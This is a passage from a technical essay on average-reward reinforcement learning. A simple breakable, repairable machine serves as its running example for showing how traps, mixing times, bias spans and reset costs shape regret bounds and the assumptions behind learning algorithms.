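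Every positive policy therefore has a gain of 0, so all of them are exactly optimal with respect to positive policies, even though their total rewards differ. A policy with x = 0.01 keeps the machine working for 1,000 steps on average and earns 802 in total, while one with x = 0.99 keeps it working for about 10 steps and earns about 10.

The gradient doesn't distinguish the two actions either. Under a positive policy, "working" is transient and has gain 0, so K_π is 0 for both "careful" and "fast". "Broken" earns nothing whatever the operator does. Both sums in the theorem are therefore zero at every positive policy, and clipped mirror ascent never moves from its starting point. The weight δ(working) depends on how long the machine lasts, but the formula multiplies it by a difference of zero.

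This problem also occurs without clipping. A softmax policy with finite parameters gives every action a positive probability, so on this machine its gain is 0 and its average-reward gradient is exactly zero. Lee and Ryu's 2025 paper contains an example with the same structure, in which always taking the best action gives a total reward of 0 and any chance of taking the other action makes it −1. They prove that nonnegative rewards rule out such a gap in the total-reward setting. That condition is not enough for average reward, because this machine has the gap even though its rewards are never negative.

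The result depends on the policy being fixed. Suppose the operator uses "fast" with probability 1/(t + 1)² at step t. Both actions then have a positive probability at every step, but the machine has a 94 per cent chance of never breaking, and the expected long-run average starting from "working" is about 0.75. A discounted learner would also get a useful signal, because the discounted total changes continuously with x and favours "careful" when γ is above 0.714. If the learner stopped at a fixed x > 0, its policy would still have gain 0, although at x = 0.000001 the machine would last ten million steps on average.

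The theorem can also be informative when a trap is avoidable. Suppose the operator has a third action, which installs a guard that permanently disables "fast". The working machine with its guard is then a closed set with gain 0.8. A policy that chooses each of the three actions with equal probability breaks the machine before installing the guard with probability 1/11, so its gain from "working" is 0.727. The values of K_π are 0.8 for installing the guard, 0.727 for "careful" and 0.655 for "fast", so the gradient favours installing the guard. With α = 0.01, the best clipped policy has a gain of 0.799. Positive policies can avoid a trap if some action locks in the good outcome, but not if avoiding it means never taking an action that stays available.

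Lee and Ryu leave open how small α must be for a given accuracy in general multichain MDPs. For weakly communicating MDPs, where positive policies can approach the true optimum, they give the formula

α = ε / (2 · (A + 1) · ‖q*‖),

where A is the number of actions and ‖q*‖ is the largest absolute action value of an optimal policy. On the repairable machine with p = 0.01, ‖q*‖ is 0.8/p = 80. For ε = 0.1, α is then about 0.0002, and a policy that uses "fast" with that probability has a gain of 0.798. The formula makes α proportional to p here, and at p = 0 no positive value is small enough.

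## How the constants grow as an outcome becomes irreversible

Most constants in this theory grow in proportion to 1/p on the repairable machine. The table gives them for the original version (q = 0). Mixing times use Wei and colleagues' threshold, a summed absolute difference of 1/4, and ε-return mixing times use ε = 0.1.

| Constant | Formula for p ≤ 0.1 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0 |
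|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing time, "always careful" | about 2.08/p | 20 | 207 | 2,079 | undefined |
| ε-return mixing time, "always careful" | about 0.8/(pε) | 80 | 800 | 7,998 | 1 |
| Span of the optimal bias | 0.8/p | 8 | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| Mismatch against "always fast" | (0.1 + p)/p | 2 | 11 | 101 | infinite |
| Longest expected transient time | 1/p | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Diameter | 1/p | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
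| Mixing time, "always fast" | at most 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| ε-return mixing time, "always fast" | at most 10/ε | 25 | 83 | 99 | 100 |

Most of these constants follow from how long a repair takes. Under "always careful", a machine that starts out broken is still broken after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and the summed difference between its state distribution and the stationary distribution is twice that probability. The difference reaches 1/4 when (1 − p)ᵗ = 1/8, so t is about (ln 8)/p, or 2.08/p. With Zurek and Chen's threshold of 1/2, t would be about 1.39/p.

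The average repair time, 1/p, is both the longest transient time and the diameter. The reward lost during that time, 0.8/p, is the span of the bias. Averaged over T steps, this loss drops to ε when T is about 0.8/(pε). In the long run, "always careful" spends all its time in "working", so the mismatch coefficient is 1 divided by the share of time that "always fast" spends there.

### Fast mixing into the broken state

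The mixing time of "always fast" barely changes with p, because the machine soon breaks and then stays broken most of the time. Starting from "working", the summed difference begins at 0.2/(0.1 + p) and shrinks by the factor 0.9 − p per step. As p falls, the initial difference approaches 2 and the factor approaches 0.9, so the mixing time levels off at 20 steps.

If a policy breaks the machine with probability b per step, the distance to its stationary distribution shrinks by the factor 1 − p − b each step. Raising the chance of breakage therefore speeds up mixing as much as raising the chance of repair by the same amount. At p = 0, a policy with b = 0.001 takes 2,079 steps to mix, one with b = 0.1 takes 20, and one with b = 1 takes a single step. Ranking these policies from shortest to longest mixing time puts the most destructive one first. At p = 0.001, "always careful" takes about 100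 times as long to mix as "always fast" and has about 80 times the gain.

The constant for "always careful" is large only because the definition takes the worst start state. Starting from "working", that policy has its stationary distribution from the first step and never enters "broken". But a learner has to try "fast" to learn its effect, and so it does enter "broken". The mixing time of the careful policy then measures how long the learner needs to recover from its own exploration.

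### Reading a regret bound as a number

MDP-OOMD requires every policy to keep visiting every state, so its theorem applies only if "careful" also breaks the machine with some small probability q. For tiny q, t_mix is still about 2.08/p, and the mismatch coefficient ρ is close to (0.1 + p)/p. At p = 0.01, the leading term of the regret bound, without constants and logarithms, is

√(t_mix³ · ρ · A · T) = √(207³ × 11 × 2 × T) ≈ √(2 × 10⁸ · T).

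Regret cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only when T exceeds about 2 × 10⁸ steps. For a run of a million steps, the bound is about 14 million, which any policy would satisfy, even one that deliberately breaks the machine. The bound starts to rule out "always fast", which loses 0.71 per step, only after about 390 million steps.

The machine is easy to learn. At p = 0.01, each use of "fast" loses 7.8 on average, so a learner that tried it 100 times and then worked carefully would lose about 780. It would see roughly ten breakages of about 100 steps each, which is ample evidence against "fast". The theorem can't be this precise because the same constants must hold for every ergodic MDP.

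The leading term also flatters the bound. The proof produces two further terms, which Wei and colleagues drop because they grow more slowly with T. One of them is

(t_mix³ · t_hit · A)^(3/4) · T^(1/4),

where t_hit is about p/q on this machine, the average time a careful operator takes to return to "broken". With q = 10⁻⁶, t_hit is about 10,000, and this term alone exceeds T until about 1.8 × 10¹¹ steps. It grows without limit as q shrinks, so an operator who almost never breaks the machine makes the guarantee worse.

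UCRL2, a model-based algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, has regret of at most 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, where D is the diameter. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) collects such coefficients because readers cannot tell from a rate alone whether the multiplier is 3 or 300. The table shows how long a run must be before each expression falls below T, with δ = 0.05 for UCRL2.

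| Expression | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP-OOMD, leading term, no constants or logarithms | 32,000 | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| UCRL2, complete bound | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| √(DSAT), the best possible rate, no constants or logarithms | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |

For small p, these run lengths grow roughly as 1/p⁴, 1/p² and 1/p. Only the 1/p rate reflects how slowly the machine recovers, and the extra growth in the other two comes from the algorithms and their proofs.

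### The jump at p = 0

The values in the first table jump at p = 0, the last column. As p falls toward 0, the span of the optimal bias and the careful policy's ε-return mixing time grow without limit. At p = 0, the span is 0 and the ε-return mixing time is one step under Kearns and Singh's multichain definition. The transient time drops to 10, which is now set by "always fast", and the careful policy no longer has an ordinary mixing time.

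Both definitions compare rewards with the gain from the same start state, and in "broken" that gain falls from 0.8 to 0. So a small constant can mean either that the machine recovers quickly or that it never recovers.

The sample bound for learning with a simulator also jumps, because it is proportional to the sum of the transient time and the span. That sum is about 10 at p = 0 and 1.8 million at p = 10⁻⁶. The learning task hardly changes, since "always careful" is the right answer in both cases.

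Mathematicians call such a jump a singular perturbation. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) traces most known cases to a matrix that loses rank when a parameter reaches its critical value, although jumps can also occur without a loss of rank. On the machine, the matrix I − P of the careful policy has rank 1 for positive p and rank 0 at p = 0. The paper also shows that the step from discounted to average reward is a singular perturbation, with the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ as the vanishing parameter.

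Close to such a point, long-run quantities can depend on details that runs of ordinary length don't reveal. Betz and Le Roux (2014), in *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains*, give a two-state example that applies directly here. If careful work breaks the machine with probability q, the machine works for a share p/(p + q) of the time in the long run. Suppose one machine has q = 10⁻¹¹ and p = 10⁻⁹, and another has these values swapped. Starting from "working", each has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking in a million careful steps, and both earn almost exactly 0.8 per step over that time. Yet the first has a gain of 0.79 and the second a gain of 0.008. Betz and Le Roux point out that simulating the chain and recording the time spent in each state fails here, and that the linear equations for the stationary distribution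 are ill-conditioned.

### Why a nearly closed trap looks closed

Suppose one broken machine has a small repair probability p and another has none. If both run with the same learner and the same random numbers, their histories are identical until the first repair, which happens within T steps with probability at most pT. The probability of any event in those T steps therefore differs by at most pT between the two machines, whatever the learner does. With p = 10⁻⁶ and T = 10,000, this is at most 0.01, although the best gain from "broken" is 0.8 for the repairable machine and 0 for the other.

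*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* shows how this fact limits learning. Until a transition happens, a learner cannot tell whether it is impossible or just very rare. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric conclude that in weakly communicating MDPs, any algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret must first suffer linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the MDP's parameters.

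What matters over a finite run is the product pT. A careful operator who starts with a broken machine earns an average of about

0.8 · [1 − (1 − e^(−pT))/(pT)]

over T steps. This is 0.004 at pT = 0.01, 0.29 at pT = 1 and 0.79 at pT = 100. Gain takes T to infinity first and so always lands in the last case, however small p is. Letting p go to 0 first would give the answer 0. Freidlin and Koralov (2016), in *Metastable distributions of Markov chains with rare transitions*, study this double limit for general finite chains. They find a finite number of regimes, depending on how fast time grows relative to the rarity of the transitions, each with its own limiting distribution.

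Chains of this kind are called metastable, or nearly decomposable in the older literature that began with Simon and Ando. According to *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains*, their states fall into groups, and the chain takes much longer to move between groups than to appear to reach equilibrium within one. A chain that appears to have settled may therefore have settled only within one group.

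In a larger environment, the trap may have many states, and escape may be rare even if no single transition has a tiny probability. Freidlin and Koralov compute the rate of leaving a group of states by weighting each state's exit rate by the share of time the chain spends there while it stays in the group. If a trap has 100 equally visited states and only one has an exit, taken with probability 1/100, then the effective p is 1/10,000. Every constant in the table that grows as 1/p would then be in the thousands or higher.

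### Which growth no algorithm can avoid

Any worst-case regret bound must grow with the diameter D, however good the proof. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved that every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) on some MDP, provided that there are at least ten states and ten actions, that D is not too small and that T ≥ DSA. Shihab and colleagues raise the coefficient to 0.02 under moderate conditions and to 0.029 under stricter ones.

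Their construction resembles a workshop of machines like the one in this example. Each machine has a good state with reward 1, which it leaves with a small probability d of order 1/D, and a bad state with reward 0. In the bad state the learner chooses among several repair methods. Each succeeds with probability d, except for one method on one machine, which succeeds with probability d + x. Three other actions move the learner between machines.

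Because most repairs fail, one attempt reveals little about a method, and the learner needs about d/x² attempts to judge it. There are on the order of SA methods, so if x is about √(d·S·A/T), the search takes up the whole run. During the search the learner loses about x/d per step, which adds up to √(SAT/d), or √(DSAT) up to constant factors.

For 40 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 100 and a million steps, the lower bound on regret is 4,000. UCRL2's upper bound is about 1.8 billion, far above the million that regret can't exceed under any behaviour. The two bounds aren't strictly comparable, because the lower one is on expected regret and the upper one holds with high probability, but they show how loosely the known constants bound regret over this many steps.

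A learner can also incur regret because of a slow recovery that does not occur in its own environment. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) pairs an MDP whose best gain is 1, and whose bias span may be as large as H, with one whose best gain is 1/2 and whose span is only 1/2. An algorithm with expected regret below T/4 in the first must have regret of at least order H·S·A in the second, because each attempt to reach the more rewarding state adds 1/2 to its regret and it must make many attempts before it can give up.

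With a simulator, the number of samples needed in weakly communicating MDPs must depend on H, the span of the optimal bias. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* removes the remaining logarithmic gap with an upper bound of order H/ε² samples per state–action pair, which matches the lower bound up to constant factors. The method requires H as an input. Planning directly in the estimated model does not, but its bound replaces H with the diameter, which is only 25 per cent larger than H on this machine. When the MDP may contain traps, Zurek and Chen's lower bound includes the transient time as well as H. Wei, Li and Yang show that both constants remain when the learner must also satisfy a constraint.

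Jin and Sidford's lower bound suggests that dependence on the mixing time is also unavoidable, but only for a learner that knows nothing else about the MDP, since the span can be small even when the mixing time is infinite. The cube of t_mix in MDP-OOMD's regret bound is avoidable even in ergodic MDPs. Ortner's algorithm has regret of order √(t_mix · S · A · T), up to logarithmic factors. At p = 0.01, this bound falls below T after about 830 steps instead of 200 million, but nobody has found an efficient way to run the algorithm.

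## Where the conditions hold and whether a learner can check them

Long recovery times are not an obstacle in systems that quickly return to normal by themselves, and service systems are the standard example. Suppose a counter has room for 20 customers. Each minute, a customer arrives with probability 0.3, and the staff finish serving one with a probability the operator can set between 0 and 0.5. At any setting, the queue grows by one with probability at least 0.15 until the room is full. The room is therefore full after 20 minutes with probability at least 0.15²⁰, however many customers it started with. This is the strongest version of Doeblin's condition, so every policy mixes and there is no trap.

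However, the constant is too small to be useful, since 0.15²⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. An operator who always serves at the highest rate clears a full room in about 100 minutes. But the condition also covers a policy nobody would use, serving at the highest rate until the room is full and then never serving again. Under that policy the room eventually fills and stays full, but filling it from empty takes 143 million minutes on average, or about 270 years. The uniform mixing time is therefore at least that long.

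If the waiting room has no limit, only some policies are stable. With n customers waiting and service at the highest rate, n² changes by at most 0.5 − 0.4n per minute on average, so long queues tend to shrink. Sridhar and Johansen assume a drift condition of this kind, which makes the system tend to return to a stable region. If the operator sets the service probability below 0.3, the condition fails and the queue grows without limit.

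The unichain condition also fails easily. If the operator of the 20-place room can lock the door and close the counter, the queue can stay at any length forever. The MDP is then communicating but not unichain, as with the machine whose operator need not order repairs.

### Resets, restarts and reset costs

When a system does not recover by itself, researchers often change the model so that it does. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* describes a general method of adding a small constant ε to every transition probability and rescaling. According to the paper, this changes each policy's objective only by an amount of order ε.

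That is correct for a policy with a single recurrent class, but with several recurrent classes the gain can jump, as in Schweitzer's example. On the machine with p = 0 and q = 0, the change makes breakage and repair equally likely under "always careful", so the gain starting from "working" drops from 0.8 to 0.4 for every positive ε.

Discounting has a similar effect because it amounts to a restart with probability 1 − γ at each step. This is why an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers "always fast" even when "fast" breaks an unrepairable machine with probability 0.001. If every restart supplies a working machine, a new one arrives every 100 steps on average, usually before the old one breaks. "Always fast" then earns 0.91 per step, compared with 0.8 for "always careful", but the 0.91 depends on replacements that an operator with only one machine does not get.

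Deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies and values with neural networks, relies on resets more explicitly. *RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) adapts soft actor-critic, a widely used discounted method, to average reward and assumes that the MDP is ergodic under every policy. But in four of its six simulated robot tasks, the robot can fall, which ends the episode. Without a reset, the robot would earn zero reward from then on, so its average reward would be zero however well it had walked before.

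They therefore adopt a technique from ATRPO, an earlier average-reward algorithm. After a fall, the simulator puts the robot back at the start. The learner records this as a transition from the state before the fall directly to the start state, and subtracts a penalty, the reset cost, from the reward.

The reset cost determines how many falls are worth accepting. If a new machine immediately replaces a broken one at a cost of c, "always fast" earns 1 − 0.1c per step on the original machine, so it beats "always careful" when c is below 2. ATRPO used a fixed cost of 100. Hisaki and Ono tested fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, a simulated walking robot, and 10 worked best.

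The paper's own method replaces the fixed reset penalty with a limit on how often resets may occur. The algorithm estimates the frequency of falls with a second action-value function, whose reward is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. It raises the penalty when falls are more frequent than the limit and lowers it when they are rarer. (The printed objective has a sign error that would make the penalty rise forever.) In the machine example, a limit of one reset per 100 steps allows the operator to use "fast" a tenth of the time. The best policy does so, and therefore destroys a machine every 100 steps on average, indefinitely.

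RVI-SAC matched or beat soft actor-critic with its best discount factor in every task except HalfCheetah. The score was the total reward over at most 1,000 steps, so the evaluation also used resets. Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but someone has to pick up and repair a real robot. If the robot can't be repaired, no choice of reset cost makes a reset possible.

### Mixing times in benchmark environments

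Recovery can be slow even when resets or a schedule guarantee it. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* proves that, in a broad class of growing environments, the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. In these environments, the optimal policy continues to spend part of its time inside some growing region, away from the region's exits. As the region grows, each visit lasts longer, so the agent takes longer to reach the rest of the environment.

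The paper tests this in environments that combine seven Atari games and in others that combine five simulated robot tasks. The environment switches tasks at random after a fixed number of steps, and a policy trained in advance for the current task chooses the actions.

The time that average rewards took to come within 10 per cent of the long-run average grew roughly in proportion to the number of games, in tests with two, four and six games of 1,000 steps each. It also grew in proportion to the time spent on each game, from 1,000 to 30,000 steps. For a common benchmark of six games with 50 million steps each, the paper extrapolates an ε-return mixing time of about 5 billion steps (about 17 full rounds of the six games) at 10 per cent error and 15 billion at 5 per cent.

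These figures are extrapolated to task durations more than 1,600 times as long as those measured. They are also averages over start states, whereas Kearns and Singh's definition uses the worst start state, which gives a mixing time at least as long. The slow mixing comes mostly from the task schedule, which no policy can change. The schedule also returns to every game, so these experiments do not test irreversible outcomes.

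A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the effect on learning. An agent moved through a grid of 1,000 cells towards a goal that changed from time to time, and it could always see where the goal was. Random actions earned a reward of 0.5 per step, and perfect actions earned 1. When there were many goals and each stayed in place for a long time, the trained agent did little better than random.

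If the agent itself could decide when to switch games, it could stay in any one of them forever, and the combined environment would not be unichain. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out that simple ways of building larger MDPs from smaller ones do not preserve the unichain condition. A deterministic MDP is unichain only if every two cycles in its transition graph share a state.

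### Checking a known model

The unichain condition may be hard to check even for someone who knows every transition probability. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves that deciding whether some policy has several recurrent classes is NP-complete. One can quickly verify such a policy when given it, but no polynomial-time method can decide whether one exists unless P = NP. This does not prove that the check takes exponential time.

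The proof translates a logic problem, 3SAT, into an MDP. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses, each listing three literals (variables or their negations). The question is whether some assignment of true and false gives every clause at least one true literal. The MDP has two central states, a and b, and two states for each variable x, "x true" and "x false". From each of these two, the policy chooses whether to go to a or b. The other transitions are as follows:

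- From a, the process moves at random to a clause or to a choice state for some variable. At a clause, the policy picks one of its three literals and moves to the matching state. At a choice state for x, it picks "x true" or "x false".
- From b, the process moves at random to a second choice state for some variable, where the policy again picks "x true" or "x false".

A policy has two recurrent classes exactly when a and b never lead to each other. For each variable, one of the two states must then lead back to a and the other back to b. The state that leads to a gives the variable's truth value. Every clause must also lead back to a, so it must contain a true literal for the policy to pick. A policy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes an MDP with only 802 states.

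According to Tsitsiklis, checking whether a deterministic MDP is unichain takes polynomial time. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives polynomial algorithms for MDPs in which one state is recurrent under every deterministic policy or has an action that keeps the process there. The waiting room meets the first condition because of its "full" state, and it meets the second once the operator can close both the door and the counter.

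Both the stronger and the weaker neighbouring conditions are easy to check. One can check the stronger condition, that every policy visits every state, by testing for each state whether the agent could avoid it forever. A graph search is enough to check the weaker condition, weak communication.

Tsitsiklis argues that weak communication, which rules out traps, is the more natural condition. If it fails, the best gain differs between states for a whole range of reward functions, not just isolated ones, and this difference creates a trap. Swapping the rewards of the two states in Bartlett and Tewari's one-way door example would create such a trap. The unichain condition remains useful for problems with constraints, where it guarantees an optimal policy that does not change over time.

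One can find a trap under particular rewards in polynomial time by using linear programming to compute the best gain from every state. Finding traps in a known model is therefore tractable, even though the hardness result makes it difficult to check whether a unichain theorem applies.

Softmax learners can also check only the policies that give every action a positive probability. These policies all have the same recurrent classes, so a single graph search is enough. But the machine with p = 0 and q = 0 passes this test even though it has a trap.

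### Estimating the mixing time from one run

These checks require knowing which transitions are possible, but a learner knows only which ones it has seen. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) studies how well a fixed policy's mixing time can be estimated from one run. It assumes that the chain is ergodic and reversible. In a reversible chain, the long-run flow between any two states is the same in both directions, which is true of every ergodic two-state chain.

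They estimate the relaxation time t_rel = 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the transition matrix other than 1. It determines the mixing time up to a logarithmic factor:

(t_rel − 1) · ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ t_rel · ln(4/d_min),

where d_min is the stationary probability of the rarest state. Up to logarithmic factors, a run of order

t_rel / (d_min · ε²)

steps is enough to estimate t_rel with relative error ε. The required length therefore depends on the unknown quantity itself and on how often the chain visits its rarest state.

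If careful work breaks the machine with a small probability q, and p is much larger than q, then t_rel = 1/(p + q) and d_min = q/(p + q), so the required run length is of order 1/(qε²). The machine breaks about 1/ε² times in a run of that length. Ignoring constants, an estimate within 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 breakages and repairs.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that every method needs data from the rare state. They compare two chains that behave identically in state 1, moving to state 2 with a small probability, say 0.001. In state 2, one chain returns to state 1 with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.5. A run of 250 steps that starts in state 1 has at least a 75 per cent chance of never leaving it, and until it does, the data contain no information about which chain produced them.

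This argument also applies to traps. If the second chain never returns from state 2, the data collected before the first visit to state 2 still have the same distribution, however long the run is. No amount of experience with a working machine can therefore show whether a broken one is repairable. Any belief about this must come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the machine works or data from other machines.

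A single repair after a breakage proves that repair is possible, but waiting without seeing one cannot prove that it is impossible. If t steps pass without a repair, the learner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p, the chance of repair per step, is below about 3/t. After 1,000 such steps, repair may still be possible, with an average repair time of about 333 steps or more.

Hsu and colleagues also construct confidence intervals from the data alone, without a prior bound on the mixing time. Their method estimates the transition probabilities out of each state from the visits to that state, after adding a small number to every count. The estimated chain is therefore always ergodic, even if the real one is not. Suppose an unrepairable machine has spent 10,000 observed steps in "broken". The method estimates a repair probability of 0.5/10,001, or an average repair time of about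 20,000 steps. The interval around this estimate is very wide and will never become narrow, because the run contains only a few steps in "working" and will never contain more.

These results concern the chain of one policy, whereas a uniform mixing assumption covers every policy. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about 10¹² deterministic policies. *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Patel, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) cites the difficulty of estimating mixing times as a reason to design algorithms that do not need them.

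### Algorithms that do not need the mixing time

Many methods use the mixing time to set a parameter, such as Mitra's step size for temporal-difference learning. PPGAE, an earlier policy-gradient method for average reward, divides a run of T steps into epochs of length

16 · t_hit · t_mix · √T · (log T)²

and changes its policy once per epoch. Patel and colleagues calculate that even with t_hit = 10 and t_mix = 1, the run must last about 6.6 billion steps to contain a single epoch.

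They study an actor-critic method that avoids this by choosing the length of each sample at random. Before each update, it draws a number J that equals j with probability 2⁻ʲ, and follows the current policy for 2ᴶ steps. Let hⱼ be the average gradient estimate over the first 2ʲ of these steps. The method then uses

h₀ + 2ᴶ · (h_J − h_{J−1}),

or just h₀ if 2ᴶ exceeds a maximum length T_max. The factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability of drawing J, so in expectation the differences add up and leave the average over T_max steps (rounded down to a power of two). With T_max = 1,024, the estimate has the same expectation as an average over 1,024 steps but takes only about 10 steps on average, provided that the method skips runs that are too long.

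The disadvantage is a larger variance, which grows with the mixing time. The method compensates with step sizes that shrink as the squared gradient estimates accumulate. After T updates, the average shortfall in gain is of order √t_mix · T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors and approximation errors. PPGAE's bound has the same rate in T but grows as t_mix².

The proof still requires T_max to be at least the mixing time of the current policy. Setting T_max to about √T gives the stated rate, so the guarantee holds only once T exceeds about t_mix². For a nearly careful operator at p = 0.001, that threshold is about two million updates. Like E3 when it tries T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner does not need to know the mixing time, but it cannot tell when it has run long enough.

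The paper's experiment does not meet this requirement. The agent must cross a 15-by-15 grid, and T_max is 4. If the agent moves one cell per step, two copies that start far apart cannot have similar distributions after four steps, so the mixing time must exceed T_max. The method still reached the goal more often than PPGAE and two other baselines. Each attempt ended at the goal or after 200 steps, so this test of an average-reward algorithm also used resets.

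Most actor-critic proofs require one convergence rate for all policies. Patel and colleagues drop this requirement but still assume that every policy has an ergodic chain. According to Ganesh and Aggarwal, the same assumption is made in a successor, MLMC-NAC, which uses the same sampling technique and reaches the best possible rate. Ganesh and Aggarwal's own method for unichain MDPs still needs each policy to have a unique stationary distribution. So does Sridhar and Johansen's analysis, which uses step sizes that do not depend on the mixing rate.

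These methods adapt to an unknown finite recovery time, but they cannot detect an infinite one. If Patel and colleagues' method ran on the machine with p = 0, every reward after the breakage would be 0. The estimated gain would fall to 0, and the gradient estimates would shrink towards 0, as they also would if the algorithm had converged to a good policy.
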